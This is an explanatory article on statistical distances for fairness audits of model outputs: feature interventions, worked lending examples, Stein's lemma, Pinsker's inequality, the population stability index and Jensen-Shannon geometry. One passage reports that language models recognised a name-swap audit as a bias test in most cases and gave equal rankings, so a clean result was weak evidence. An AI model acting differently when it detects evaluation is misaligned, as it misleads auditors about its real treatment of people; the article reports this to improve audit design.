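# Choosing a distance between model output distributions in fairness audits: Kullback-Leibler, Jensen-Shannon, total variation and Wasserstein

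## What is compared when one feature is changed

A fairness audit of a machine-learning model checks whether the model treats people differently because of a protected feature such as gender or race. One common design is a feature intervention, in which the auditor runs the model with the feature set to one value, then to another, and compares the outputs. Most models produce probabilities or scores, so the auditor has two probability distributions to compare. To measure how far apart they are, the auditor needs a statistical distance, a rule that turns a pair of distributions into one number. Four common choices are Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, total variation (TV) distance and Wasserstein distance. They measure different things, and one can be large while another is small for the same pair of outputs.

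In the lending audit *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used four open language models as mortgage underwriters on 8,373 real applications, all from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They ran each application once as recorded and once with two fields changed: the neighbourhood's relative income and its minority share. They replaced these with values from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area and kept everything about the applicant the same. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications as recorded and 34.0% of the altered versions. The gap can only come from the two altered fields. Attributing it to minority share alone is a little harder because relative income also changed, though the matching kept that change within a 10% tolerance.

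Many fairness studies sort people by group and compare the groups' outputs, without changing any feature. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) reports a yearly chance of a motor-insurance claim of 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women. These figures come from different drivers, so the gap may reflect any other feature on which the men and women in the data differ.

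*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example in which observing a feature and setting it produce different results. A model takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, returns the first and ignores the second. In the data the two inputs always agree. People whose second input is 1 therefore all get output 1 and the rest get 0, so the two groups' output distributions differ as much as possible. If the second input is instead set to 1 for everyone and the first is left unchanged, the average output stays at one half. A distance can be computed for either comparison, so a reported distance means little unless the reader knows which comparison was made.

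### Flipping an input, or changing what follows from it

An auditor can change one feature, such as gender, and hold every other input fixed. Or the auditor can estimate what the person's whole file would have looked like with a different gender, and change every entry that gender influences before rerunning the model. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) calls the first comparison *ceteris paribus* (all else equal) and the second *mutatis mutandis* (with the appropriate adjustments). In its example, a university grants tenure on publication counts alone and turns down Clara, who has 12 papers. It also turns down Mike, who has 12, so the *ceteris paribus* comparison shows no sign of discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and if motherhood reduced her publication count, the better comparison may be Vincent, who has 18 papers and gets tenure.

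A great practical advantage of the plain flip is that it needs no theory of society. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real feature from the value plugged into the algorithm. For the plugged-in value, the only causal fact the auditor needs is that inputs cause the output. The flip then tests only whether the model responds directly to this input.

Flipping only the protected attribute in a model's input misses proxies. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of an insurer that prices policies by the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If colour is the pricing model's only input, there is no race field to flip, so the test finds nothing. Changing race in the causal sense changes the colour of some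 people's cars, and therefore their premiums.

To make such a change, Kusner and colleagues need a causal model, a set of equations that compute each observed variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors. The analyst infers the background factors that fit what is known about the person, replaces the equation for the protected feature with a constant, and recomputes every variable that the feature affects, directly or indirectly. Everything else stays fixed. Later writers sometimes describe the plain flip instead. For example, the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues' criterion, with the proviso that "all other attributes remain constant".

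Whether an audit changes only the protected feature or also the features it influences can change the result severalfold. Álvarez and Ruggieri tried both on 21,790 law school applicants and a simulated admission rule that used only grades and test scores. For each non-white applicant, they compared the rejection rate among the 50 most similar non-white applicants with the rate among 50 similar white ones, without rerunning a model. They found 61 possible cases of discrimination when they matched the white group to the applicant's actual grades and scores, and 337 when they matched it to the grades and scores a causal model predicted for the same applicant as a white person. For gender the counts were much closer, at 229 and 253, which fits their finding that gender influenced grades and scores less than race did.

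The causal version, however, depends on having a good causal model. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, object that auditors often have no such model and that a wrong one can mislead. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, fitted two plausible causal models to a German credit dataset, differing only in whether gender affects credit risk directly. He set all 300 test applicants to female, then to male, and each time approved everyone with a predicted probability of good credit of at least 0.70. Under the model with the direct link, the approval rate was 45.0 percentage points lower when everyone was female than when everyone was male. Under the other model, it was 9.7 points higher. The two models ranked applicants about equally well, so accuracy is not enough to choose between them.

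Simply flipping a feature can also produce unrealistic records. Changing "woman" to "man" in a file that records maternity leave creates an input unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Black and colleagues instead pair each woman with a similar man, using a mapping that turns the distribution of women into the distribution of men with the least total change. The model then receives only realistic inputs, but a difference in its outputs within a pair does not show that gender caused the difference.

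Prompts for language models often have no gender or race field to overwrite, so the auditor changes a cue instead. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of mortgage prompts with the same finances, one with a typically Black name and the other with a typically White name. The results can depend on which cue is chosen. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues in which, over 14.8 million prompts, different cues for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways.

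An obvious flip may also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models identical applications under four names, side by side. The models ranked them equal every time and, when asked what the request was for, called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also ranked candidates equal whenever the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. A distance of zero from such a test is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

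### Where the two distributions come from

For a single person, the distribution is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible labels, and changing the feature gives a second set. In a language model, the labels can be the possible next tokens (words or fragments of words). *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares next-token probabilities before and after an intervention on the model, position by position, and averages the distances. This requires access to the probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues ran their models in a mode that always picks the most likely token, so each application gave one decision, and their distributions exist only across applicants.

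In a population, each person has one score, such as a predicted probability of repayment, and the distribution is the spread of those scores. Álvarez's credit experiment uses two such distributions, one with everybody set to female and the other with everybody set to male. Two distributions can match even when individual people's scores have changed, so those changes need to be examined separately.

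Language models are a further case, because they can answer one prompt in many ways. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, had GPT-2 continue a sentence about a friend 1,000 times with the friend described as a baker and 1,000 times with the friend described as an accountant. A commercial sentiment classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 1. The continuations about the baker were more positive, and the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13. Any bias in the classifier's scoring also affects this distance.

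### A lender with three outcomes

Suppose a lender's model can reject an applicant (score 0), send the application to manual review (0.5) or approve it (1). For one applicant, with the gender field set to "man", the probabilities of these outcomes are P = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). With the field set to "woman" and nothing else changed, they are Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The change moves a probability of 0.1 from approval to rejection.

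A reader can see the change in six numbers without computing a distance, but real audits involve thousands of files or possible tokens, and there a single number has uses that a table does not. It lets the auditor set a tolerance, as Huang and colleagues do when they count a model as fair in sentiment if the distance stays below a chosen threshold for every swap. It also puts features on one scale. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines a feature's causal relevance as the largest distance between the output distributions under any two of its values, which is zero exactly when setting the feature has no effect. A distance can also be used to match experiments. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, the researchers adjust a control intervention until it shifts the output by the same JS divergence as the intervention under study. However, a distance leaves out detail, including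 who was disadvantaged, so an auditor also has to report the direction of the change.

*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives the standard formulas for KL, TV and Wasserstein. Below, x runs over the three outcomes and ln is the natural logarithm.

KL divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the log of P's probability divided by Q's:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

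KL(P, Q) is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.0811 + 0 + 0.1116 = 0.0305, and KL(Q, P) is 0.0324.

JS divergence compares each distribution with their half-and-half mixture M and averages the results:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The mixture is (0.25, 0.3, 0.45). P lies at a KL divergence of 0.0081 from it and Q at 0.0076, so JS is 0.0078.

TV distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For a finite list of outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

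TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

This gives ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.10, and "approve" is an event on which the two differ by that much.

The Wasserstein-1 distance, or W1, is the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn P into Q:

W1(P, Q) = min E|X − Y|

In this formula, X is a score drawn from P, Y is a score drawn from Q, E is the average, and the minimum is over all couplings, the possible ways of pairing the two draws. The optimal coupling moves 0.1 of the probability from score 1 to score 0, a distance of 1, so W1 is 0.10. W1 equals TV here only because the probability moved across the whole scale. Only the W1 formula uses the score values 0, 0.5 and 1. KL, JS and TV depend only on the ratios of P's to Q's probabilities, so they are called f-divergences.

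### Symmetry, support and the triangle inequality

A distance is symmetric if swapping P and Q leaves it unchanged. Jensen-Shannon, total variation and Wasserstein-1 are symmetric. Kullback-Leibler is not (it is 0.0305 in one direction and 0.0324 in the other), so an auditor who uses it must state which setting came first.

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with positive probability. KL is finite here because P and Q both have all three outcomes in their support. If the model never approved the applicant as a woman but sometimes did as a man, KL(P, Q) would be infinite. JS is at most ln 2 (about 0.693), TV is at most 1, and W1 is at most the length of the scale, which is also 1 for this lender.

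The triangle inequality requires that the direct distance between two distributions never exceed the length of a detour through a third. Suppose the auditor also leaves the gender field blank and gets R = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The measures then give:

| Measure | Man to woman | Woman to blank | Man to blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0305 | 0.0288 | 0.1168 |
| JS divergence | 0.0078 | 0.0072 | 0.0296 |
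| Square root of JS | 0.0884 | 0.0847 | 0.1721 |
| TV distance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| W1 distance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

For KL, the direct distance from "man" to blank is nearly twice the sum of the distances from "man" to "woman" and from "woman" to blank, which violates the triangle inequality. JS divergence also violates it, but its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, does not. TV, W1 and the Jensen-Shannon distance are metrics, meaning that they are symmetric, are zero only between identical distributions and satisfy the triangle inequality. This can save an auditor with many settings to test from comparing every pair directly. If "man" and "woman" are within 0.10 of each other in TV, and so are "woman" and blank, then "man" and blank are at most 0.20 apart. With KL, the distance from "man" to blank can be large even if the other two are small.

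## The case for Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL divergence measures how strongly a model's outputs reveal the setting that produced them. Suppose an auditor sees one decision from the three-outcome lender without knowing whether the gender field held "man" or "woman". An approval has probability 0.5 with "man" and 0.4 with "woman", so it favours "man" by 5 to 4. A rejection favours "woman" by 3 to 2. Manual review is equally likely either way.

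Statisticians call the logarithm of such a ratio the weight of evidence, a term that I. J. Good popularised. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the evidence from separate outputs adds up. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) lists this additivity among the properties from which Good derived the formula. For the lender, an approval adds 0.223 to the evidence for "man" and a rejection subtracts 0.405. When the field holds "man", these outcomes have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the average evidence for "man" is 0.0305 per output, which is KL(P, Q). When the field holds "woman", the average evidence for "woman" is 0.0324 per output, which is KL(Q, P).

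At a divergence of 0.0305 per output, an auditor needs about 98 outputs on average to reach evidence of 20 to 1, which corresponds to a total of ln 20, or about 3.0. An auditor who can read the probabilities directly doesn't need to draw 98 decisions, but the figure still expresses the size of the effect, because someone who saw only decisions would need about that many to tell the two settings apart.

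Individual runs vary a good deal around this average. In about one in ten runs of 98, the total evidence would favour the wrong setting, and in about half of all runs it would fall short of 20 to 1. *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point for cosmology, where researchers use KL to forecast whether data could separate two models of the universe. A large KL means that the data favour the true model strongly on average, but it does not measure how often a single dataset will favour the wrong one.

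### Stein's lemma

KL also sets the error rate of the best possible test. Suppose an auditor receives n independent outputs, all from one setting, and must name the setting. The auditor caps the chance of mistaking "man" outputs for "woman" outputs at, say, 5%. Let β be the lowest chance of the opposite mistake that any test can then achieve. Stein's lemma gives the speed at which β shrinks:

(1/n) ln β → −KL(P, Q) as n grows

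Burnashev (2022), in *On Stein's lemma in hypotheses testing in general non-asymptotic case*, traces the result to an unpublished paper by the statistician Charles Stein. For the lender, each extra output eventually cuts β by about 3%, so every 98 extra outputs cut it about twentyfold. No test can beat this rate in the long run, so KL depends on the two distributions and not on the auditor's choice of test.

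With few outputs, the lemma approximates the actual error poorly. At n = 98, the best test with a 5% cap on mistaking "man" outputs for "woman" outputs still makes the reverse mistake about a fifth of the time.

Some fairness audits accumulate evidence as each result arrives. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), an imaginary sceptic bets against the system's fairness, and the audit rejects fairness once her wealth passes a preset threshold. Forré (2026), in *The Type-II Error of Test Supermartingales*, proves that when both distributions are known, the logarithm of the sceptic's wealth cannot grow faster on average than the KL divergence. He also proves that fast average growth guarantees nothing about her wealth at a fixed deadline, because one very bad early bet can wipe out the gains that later bets would bring.

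### Long texts, token by token

A language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the text so far, so the log of the ratio between two such probabilities is a sum with one term per token. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to prove the chain rule:

KL(P, Q) = Σ E[KL(Pₜ, Qₜ)]

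P and Q are distributions over whole responses, Pₜ and Qₜ are the next-token distributions at position t given the text so far, and E is the average over texts drawn from P.

Suppose a lender's model writes a 300-token letter, and changing the applicant's gender in the prompt shifts the next-token distribution by an average KL of 0.01. The KL for the whole letter is the sum over its tokens, 3.0, so a single letter carries about as much evidence of the gender setting as 98 lending decisions, even though a reader might notice nothing at any one word. The auditor can also use the terms of the sum to see where in the letter the difference arises. The JS and TV values for a whole text are not the sums of their values for the tokens.

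The chain rule requires the preceding text to come from the first of the two distributions, as *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out. If P is the distribution of letters when the prompt says "man" and Q is the distribution when it says "woman", an auditor who generates letters from Q and adds up KL(Pₜ, Qₜ) along them does not get the KL between P and Q in either direction.

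Calculating KL exactly for whole texts would require summing over every possible text, so auditors average the log-ratio over a sample. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that the log-ratio of a single sampled text can be negative, although the true KL never is. Adding up the exact next-token KLs along the sampled texts avoids negative estimates.

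### When one version is the reference

KL's asymmetry can be useful when one distribution is a standard and the other a departure from it. For example, an auditor might use the model's output with the recorded gender, or a regulator's target, as the standard. The two errors in Stein's lemma are asymmetric in the same way, and Burnashev notes that the lemma suits cases where one error is much more serious than the other.

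Soares, Rodrigues and Delgado (2018), in *Measure of gap and inequalities in basic education students proficiencies*, used KL to compare Brazilian pupils' test scores with a reference distribution of where pupils should be, and to compare social groups with each other. They rejected comparing averages because it detects only one kind of difference, whereas KL responds to any change in the shape of the distribution. KL is never negative and cannot show whether a group is ahead or behind, so they added a plus or minus sign from a separate calculation.

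The order of the two distributions also matters because KL is most sensitive to outcomes that the first distribution allows and the second nearly rules out. Suppose an applicant with a weak file has a 5% chance of approval with "man" and a 0.05% chance with "woman". TV is about 0.05, half its value in the main lending example. KL(P, Q) is 0.18, six times its value there, because approval is a hundred times less likely under Q than under P. An auditor may well want such a large value, since the model almost never approves this applicant as a woman. KL(Q, P) is only 0.05.

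Studies of bias in language models differ on which distribution comes first in KL. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) puts the desired share of men and women in a profession first and the model's share second. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) compares the model's gender and race shares with an even split and divides by the largest possible KL, which is finite only when the model's distribution comes first. The order matters most when the model gives one group a share near zero. Suppose the desired split is half and half, and the model's share of women falls from 1% to 0.1%. With the desired split first, KL rises from 1.61 to 2.76. With the model first, it rises only from 0.64 to 0.69. Both studies measure how far a model's associations lie from a target, without changing a feature to see its effect.

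### The population stability index

Banks have used a form of KL for decades. After a bank builds a credit-scoring model, it checks whether new applicants still resemble the people in the original data. Analysts divide the scores into bins, count the share of people in each bin then and now, and compute the population stability index (PSI):

PSI(P, Q) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here x runs over the bins. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, split the sum to show that PSI equals KL(P, Q) + KL(Q, P), so it is symmetric. An auditor can apply it to a feature intervention by letting P be the shares of applicants in each score bin when everyone's gender field is set to "man" and Q the shares when it is set to "woman". With the lender's three outcomes as bins, PSI is 0.0305 + 0.0324 = 0.063.

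The usual PSI cut-offs come from a 1994 book by the credit-scoring specialist Edward Lewis. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, found no earlier reference to the index. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may require the bank to rebuild the model. Potgieter and colleagues call these cut-offs arbitrary because Lewis did not tie them to a particular size of shift or to the number of people in the sample. In their simulation with 50 people, ten bins and no real change, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples.

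The thresholds also differ between sources. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a population as stable up to 0.02 and moderately changed up to 0.10, and they regard such thresholds as coming from long experience. The lender's 0.063 would count as moderate drift under these limits but would need no action under Lewis's cut-offs.

Lewis's lower cut-off is too lenient for a fairness audit. If a lender approved 57.5% of applications with "man" in the field and 42.5% of the same applications with "woman", the PSI of the decisions would be 0.09, so a gap of 15 percentage points in approvals would require no action. The cut-offs may suit deciding when to rebuild a model, but an auditor has no reason to use them to judge discrimination.

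The formula itself transfers more easily. *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Burakov and Sudjianto, 2026) computes it between male and female loan applicants for eight features in the Home Credit dataset. The paper compares the groups without changing anything, and it compares features that go into a model, not the model's outputs. Income type had the largest value, 0.35. Pensioners made up 29.7% of the women and 15.0% of the men, and government employees 31.3% of the women and 18.6% of the men. These two bins contribute about 0.17 of the 0.35, so the index helps to show where the groups differ as well as by how much. The paper treats the conventional cut-offs as rules of thumb and leaves it to legal judgement whether such a gap is acceptable.

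### Objections and Pinsker's inequality

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Amazon Web Services' *Kullback-Leibler Divergence (KL)*, a manual page for a bias-detection tool, compares two groups of loan applicants with approval rates of 80% and 30%. KL is 0.53 with the higher-rate group first and 0.58 with the other first. When one distribution is clearly the reference, the auditor can fix the order in advance. In a comparison of outputs for "man" and "woman", there is often no natural reference, so the order is arbitrary.

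KL also fails the triangle inequality, as the lender's three gender settings showed. This happens because, for small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the shift. Moving twice as much probability from approval to rejection nearly quadruples KL, from 0.0305 to 0.1168. The square roots of the three KL values satisfy the inequality in this example, with 0.344 for the two steps together and 0.342 for the direct comparison, but this is not guaranteed in general.

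KL's lack of an upper limit is a more serious problem when an auditor averages over many people, because a few extreme cases can dominate the result. Sudjianto and Burakov imagine an income bracket that holds 10% of good borrowers and 0.1% of bad ones. This bracket alone adds 0.46 to the index, more than Lewis's highest cut-off for the whole population. If a probability falls to zero, KL can become infinite unless the auditor adds a small smoothing constant. For comparisons across protected groups, Sudjianto and Burakov recommend JS divergence instead, which is bounded and symmetric. Dividing KL by its maximum, as *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* does, works only if the reference distribution is fixed and gives every outcome some probability.

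KL has no everyday unit either. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, which mean little to a court or a loan applicant. One translation is the odds of 20 to 1 after 98 outputs. Samandar and colleagues give the formula for another, in which two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie d standard deviations apart have a KL of d²/2. The lender's 0.0305 is therefore the KL of two such curves about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Neither translation gives a natural pass mark. Samandar and colleagues found that researchers studying the shape of the universe had used thresholds as different as 1 and 4.6 for when two models become distinguishable, and they conclude that no threshold carries over from one problem to another.

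Pinsker's inequality answers part of the last two objections by converting KL into a limit on differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P, Q) / 2)

For the lender, the right-hand side is √(0.0305 / 2) = 0.123, so a KL of 0.0305 means that the probability of any event, such as approval or rejection, can differ by at most 12.3 percentage points between the two settings. The actual TV is 0.10. The bound can be close to the actual gap, as in Amazon's example, where the bound is 51.7 points and approval rates differ by 50 points.

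An auditor can also use the inequality to set a tolerance. If KL is at most 0.02, no outcome's probability changes by more than 10 percentage points, and if KL is at most 0.005, none changes by more than 5. The inequality holds with P and Q in either order, so the auditor may use the smaller of the two KL values.

A large KL does not guarantee a large gap. The applicant whose approval chance fell from 5% to 0.05% has a KL of 0.18, which allows a gap of up to 30 points, but the actual gap is about 5 points. Once KL exceeds 2, as it does for the 300-token letter with a KL of 3.0, the bound is above 1 and excludes nothing.

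## The case for Jensen-Shannon divergence

JS divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so its value doesn't depend on their order and cannot become infinite, as KL can. For the lender, this average is the mixture M = (0.25, 0.3, 0.45), which gives the applicant's chances of rejection, review and approval when a fair coin decides whether the gender field holds "man" or "woman".

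The lender's JS of 0.0078 is the average of the two settings' KL divergences from M:

KL(P, M) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) = −0.0446 + 0 + 0.0527 = 0.0081

KL(Q, M) = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0547 + 0 − 0.0471 = 0.0076

*Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Briët and Harremoës, 2008) shows that M, the midpoint of P and Q, is the one distribution with the smallest average KL from them. If the auditor used an even split between the three outcomes instead of M, the average would be 0.0393.

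### Guessing the setting from one output

Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, interpret JS in a way that can be pictured as a guessing game. An auditor tosses a fair coin to set the gender field to "man" or "woman", then runs the model once. A colleague who knows P and Q sees the output and guesses how the coin landed. JS is the average amount of information the output gives her about the coin.

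Before she sees the output, the chance of "man" is 50%. An approval raises it to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%, a rejection lowers it to 40%, and a manual review leaves it at 50%. The information she gains is the KL divergence of her new probabilities from the old ones, which is 0.0062 for an approval, 0.0201 for a rejection and 0 for a review. Approvals make up 45% of the outputs in this game and rejections 25%, so the average gain is 0.45 × 0.0062 + 0.25 × 0.0201 = 0.0078.

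The main properties of JS follow from the game. JS is symmetric because swapping the two sides of the coin changes nothing. It cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.693, or one bit), because a fair coin flip contains that much information and no output can reveal more. For small changes, JS is about a quarter of KL, because the colleague starts from even odds and M lies halfway between the two settings. The lender's KL of 0.0305 therefore gives a JS of about 0.0076, so the output reveals about 1.1% of the information in the coin flip.

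JS also stays finite when one distribution gives an outcome zero probability. For the earlier applicant with a weak file, whose chance of approval falls from 5% with "man" to 0.05% with "woman", KL(P, Q) is 0.18 and JS is 0.0164. If the chance with "woman" were zero, KL(P, Q) would be infinite, while JS would rise only to 0.0176.

This stability matters in experiments that average over many cases. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict how simulated agents would move through a small grid in search of objects. In one test, they took situations in which an agent had just reached a certain square and created two versions of each, one where the other objects swapped places and one where they stayed put. They measured the JS divergence between the agent's action probabilities in the two versions. This is the same design as a feature intervention.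 The agents' action probabilities often changed when the swap happened within their field of view and did not change when it happened outside it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues generally got similar results with KL and JS, but the KL estimates varied more. They explain that KL is very sensitive to outcomes that one distribution gives almost no probability, which were common in their data on where agents would go and what they believed. Adding a little probability to every outcome would have made KL less sensitive, but they preferred to avoid an arbitrary setting. They report this in an appendix without figures, so it supports the choice of JS but doesn't show how much the choice matters.

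### What a JS value implies about total variation

An auditor can convert JS into limits on the TV distance. Restated for a TV that runs from 0 to 1, the bounds that Briët and Harremoës give are:

TV²/2 ≤ JS ≤ ln 2 × TV

For the lender, TV is 0.10, so JS must lie between 0.005 and 0.069. The actual JS of 0.0078 is near the bottom of that range.

The guessing game shows how JS reaches its upper limit. Suppose the model sends 90% of applications to manual review under both settings. With "man" it approves the other 10%, and with "woman" it rejects them. TV is 0.10. In nine games out of ten the colleague sees a review and learns nothing, and in the tenth she learns the coin's side for certain. JS is therefore 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069. Now suppose the model only approves or rejects, with approval rates of 55% for "man" and 45% for "woman". TV is again 0.10, but each output is only weak evidence, and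 JS is 0.005. This difference is an argument for JS, since a model that approves only men and rejects only women may trouble an auditor more than one that approves 55% of men and 45% of women.

Read in the other direction, the bounds turn a JS value into a range for TV:

JS / ln 2 ≤ TV ≤ √(2 JS)

The lender's JS of 0.0078 means that TV lies between 0.011 and 0.125. The upper bound is about as tight as the 0.123 that Pinsker's inequality gives from KL. KL gives no lower bound on TV, because a tiny change in probability can produce a very large KL. A large JS, by contrast, always means a large difference in the probability of some event. If JS is 0.35, for example, TV is at least 0.50.

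### More than two settings or groups

The guessing game works with any number of settings. Suppose that the auditor also leaves the gender field blank, which gives R = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and picks one of the three settings at random. The mixture is now (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and JS is the average KL of the three distributions from it:

JS = ⅓ (0.0305 + 0 + 0.0288) = 0.0197

The ceiling becomes ln 3, or about 1.099. The settings need not be equally likely. In general, the auditor gives each distribution P₁, P₂, … a weight w₁, w₂, …, with weights that add up to 1:

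JS = Σ wₖ KL(Pₖ, M), where M = Σ wₖ Pₖ

This weighted JS equals the mutual information between the setting and the output, which is how much an observer learns about one, on average, from seeing the other. It is zero only when the output is independent of the setting.

Fairness researchers have used mutual information since at least 2012, when Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues proposed a "prejudice index", the mutual information between a model's decisions and a protected feature, and added it to the training objective as a penalty. Their index compares groups of people as they appear in the data, whereas in the guessing game a coin flip sets the feature.

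The weights matter when an auditor compares groups. If 90% of applicants are men and 10% are women, the mixture lies close to the men's distribution, and the lender's JS falls from 0.0078 to 0.0029 even though the lender treats men and women exactly as before. An auditor who wants to measure treatment, or to compare lenders with different applicants, should weight the groups equally. This is easy in a feature intervention, because the auditor chooses how often to use each setting.

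The weighted form can also reveal discrimination that a separate check of each feature misses. Suppose a lender approves 60% of White men and Black women but 40% of Black men and White women, and the four groups are equally large. Men and women then have the same approval rate, and so do Black and White applicants. JS is zero for gender and for race, but 0.020 for the four groups together.

Researchers call this problem fairness gerrymandering. In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) address it during training by penalizing any statistical link between the predictions and the protected features, including combinations of features. The penalty is distance covariance, which also works for continuous features such as age. They recommend JS for choosing how strong the penalty should be, because it shows how far the groups' prediction distributions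 still differ. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, a penalty that considered only whether people were Caucasian narrowed the gap between Caucasian and non-Caucasian people but left gaps between men and women and among the individual ethnic groups.

### The square root and the triangle inequality

JS divergence breaks the triangle inequality, as the lender's three gender settings showed. So does the symmetric version of KL used in the population stability index, which adds the KL values in both directions. Cook's *Turning K-L divergence into a metric* gives an example with yes-or-no outcomes that have probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%. Under symmetric KL, the steps from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 30% add up to 0.135, but the direct comparison of 10% with 30% gives 0.270. With the JS distance, the two steps add up to 0.182 and the direct comparison gives 0.180,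 so the inequality holds.

Endres and Schindelin proved that the JS distance obeys the triangle inequality. They start with a single outcome, to which two distributions give probabilities p and q, and introduce a third value r. The distance from p to r plus the distance from r to q is smallest when r equals p or q, where it equals the distance from p to q. Minkowski's inequality then extends the result from one outcome to the whole distribution. In the same year, Ferdinand Österreicher and Igor Vajda published a metric result for a wider family of divergences that includes JS.

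The square root is also the largest power of JS that is a metric. Okamura (2025), in *Metrization of Powers of the Jensen–Shannon Divergence*, proves that any higher power violates the triangle inequality for some distributions. This happens because doubling a very small shift multiplies JS by about four. The square root of JS then roughly doubles, which the inequality just allows, but any higher power more than doubles.

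Besides sparing an auditor some comparisons, the inequality can speed up clustering and the search for nearest neighbours, as Okamura notes.

### Placing interventions on a map

The JS distance has a stronger property than the triangle inequality. In 2004, Bent Fuglede and Flemming Topsøe presented the result that every distribution can be placed as a point in a Hilbert space so that the straight-line distance between any two points is exactly the JS distance between their distributions. A Hilbert space has the geometry of a flat map, including right angles and Pythagoras's theorem, but can have any number of coordinates, even infinitely many. Fuglede's construction of these points uses a logarithmic spiral.

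Briët and Harremoës reach the same result through a theorem of the mathematician Isaac Schoenberg, which supplies a test. Take any distributions P₁, P₂, … and any numbers c₁, c₂, … that add up to zero. The JS distance fits into a Hilbert space if the following always holds, and they prove that it does:

Σ cᵢ cⱼ JS(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) ≤ 0, summed over all pairs i and j

Many metrics fail this test. Suppose a lender has four outcomes: rejection, review, a small loan and a large loan. Changing the applicant's gender moves 0.1 of the probability from review to rejection, and changing their race moves 0.1 from a large loan to a small one. The auditor tries all four combinations of gender and race. Two combinations are 0.1 apart in TV if they differ in one feature and 0.2 apart if they differ in both.

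No flat map can show these distances. A white man and a Black woman are 0.2 apart, and a white woman and a Black man are each 0.1 from both of them. On a flat map, the white woman and the Black man would both have to lie at the midpoint between the first two, but they are 0.2 apart. Taking the square root of each distance solves the problem, because the four points then form a square with sides of 0.316 and diagonals of 0.447. If the lender's probabilities with a white man are (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2), the JS distances also form a square, with sides of 0.110 and diagonals of 0.155.

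The triangle inequality doesn't matter for a single comparison of "man" with "woman". It becomes useful when an auditor tests, say, 50 first names and wants to know whether the model's outputs group them by race or gender, since there are 1,225 pairs of names, too many to read one by one. Acharyya, Banerjee and Boley, in *Bregman Divergences and Triangle Inequality*, say that divergences such as KL are asymmetric and don't satisfy the triangle inequality, which they call a major concern when researchers use them for clustering and mapping.

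In a Hilbert space, the auditor can average the points for several names and measure how far another name lies from that average. The JS values alone are enough for the calculation. The squared distance from a distribution P to the average of n others is

(average of JS(P, Pᵢ)) − ½ (average of JS(Pᵢ, Pⱼ))

where the second average runs over all n² pairs, including each distribution with itself. Standard clustering methods need exactly this quantity, because they assign each point to the nearest average. The average point usually corresponds to no actual distribution, however, since distributions fill only a small part of the space. An auditor who wants a typical set of probabilities for the group should use the mixture instead.

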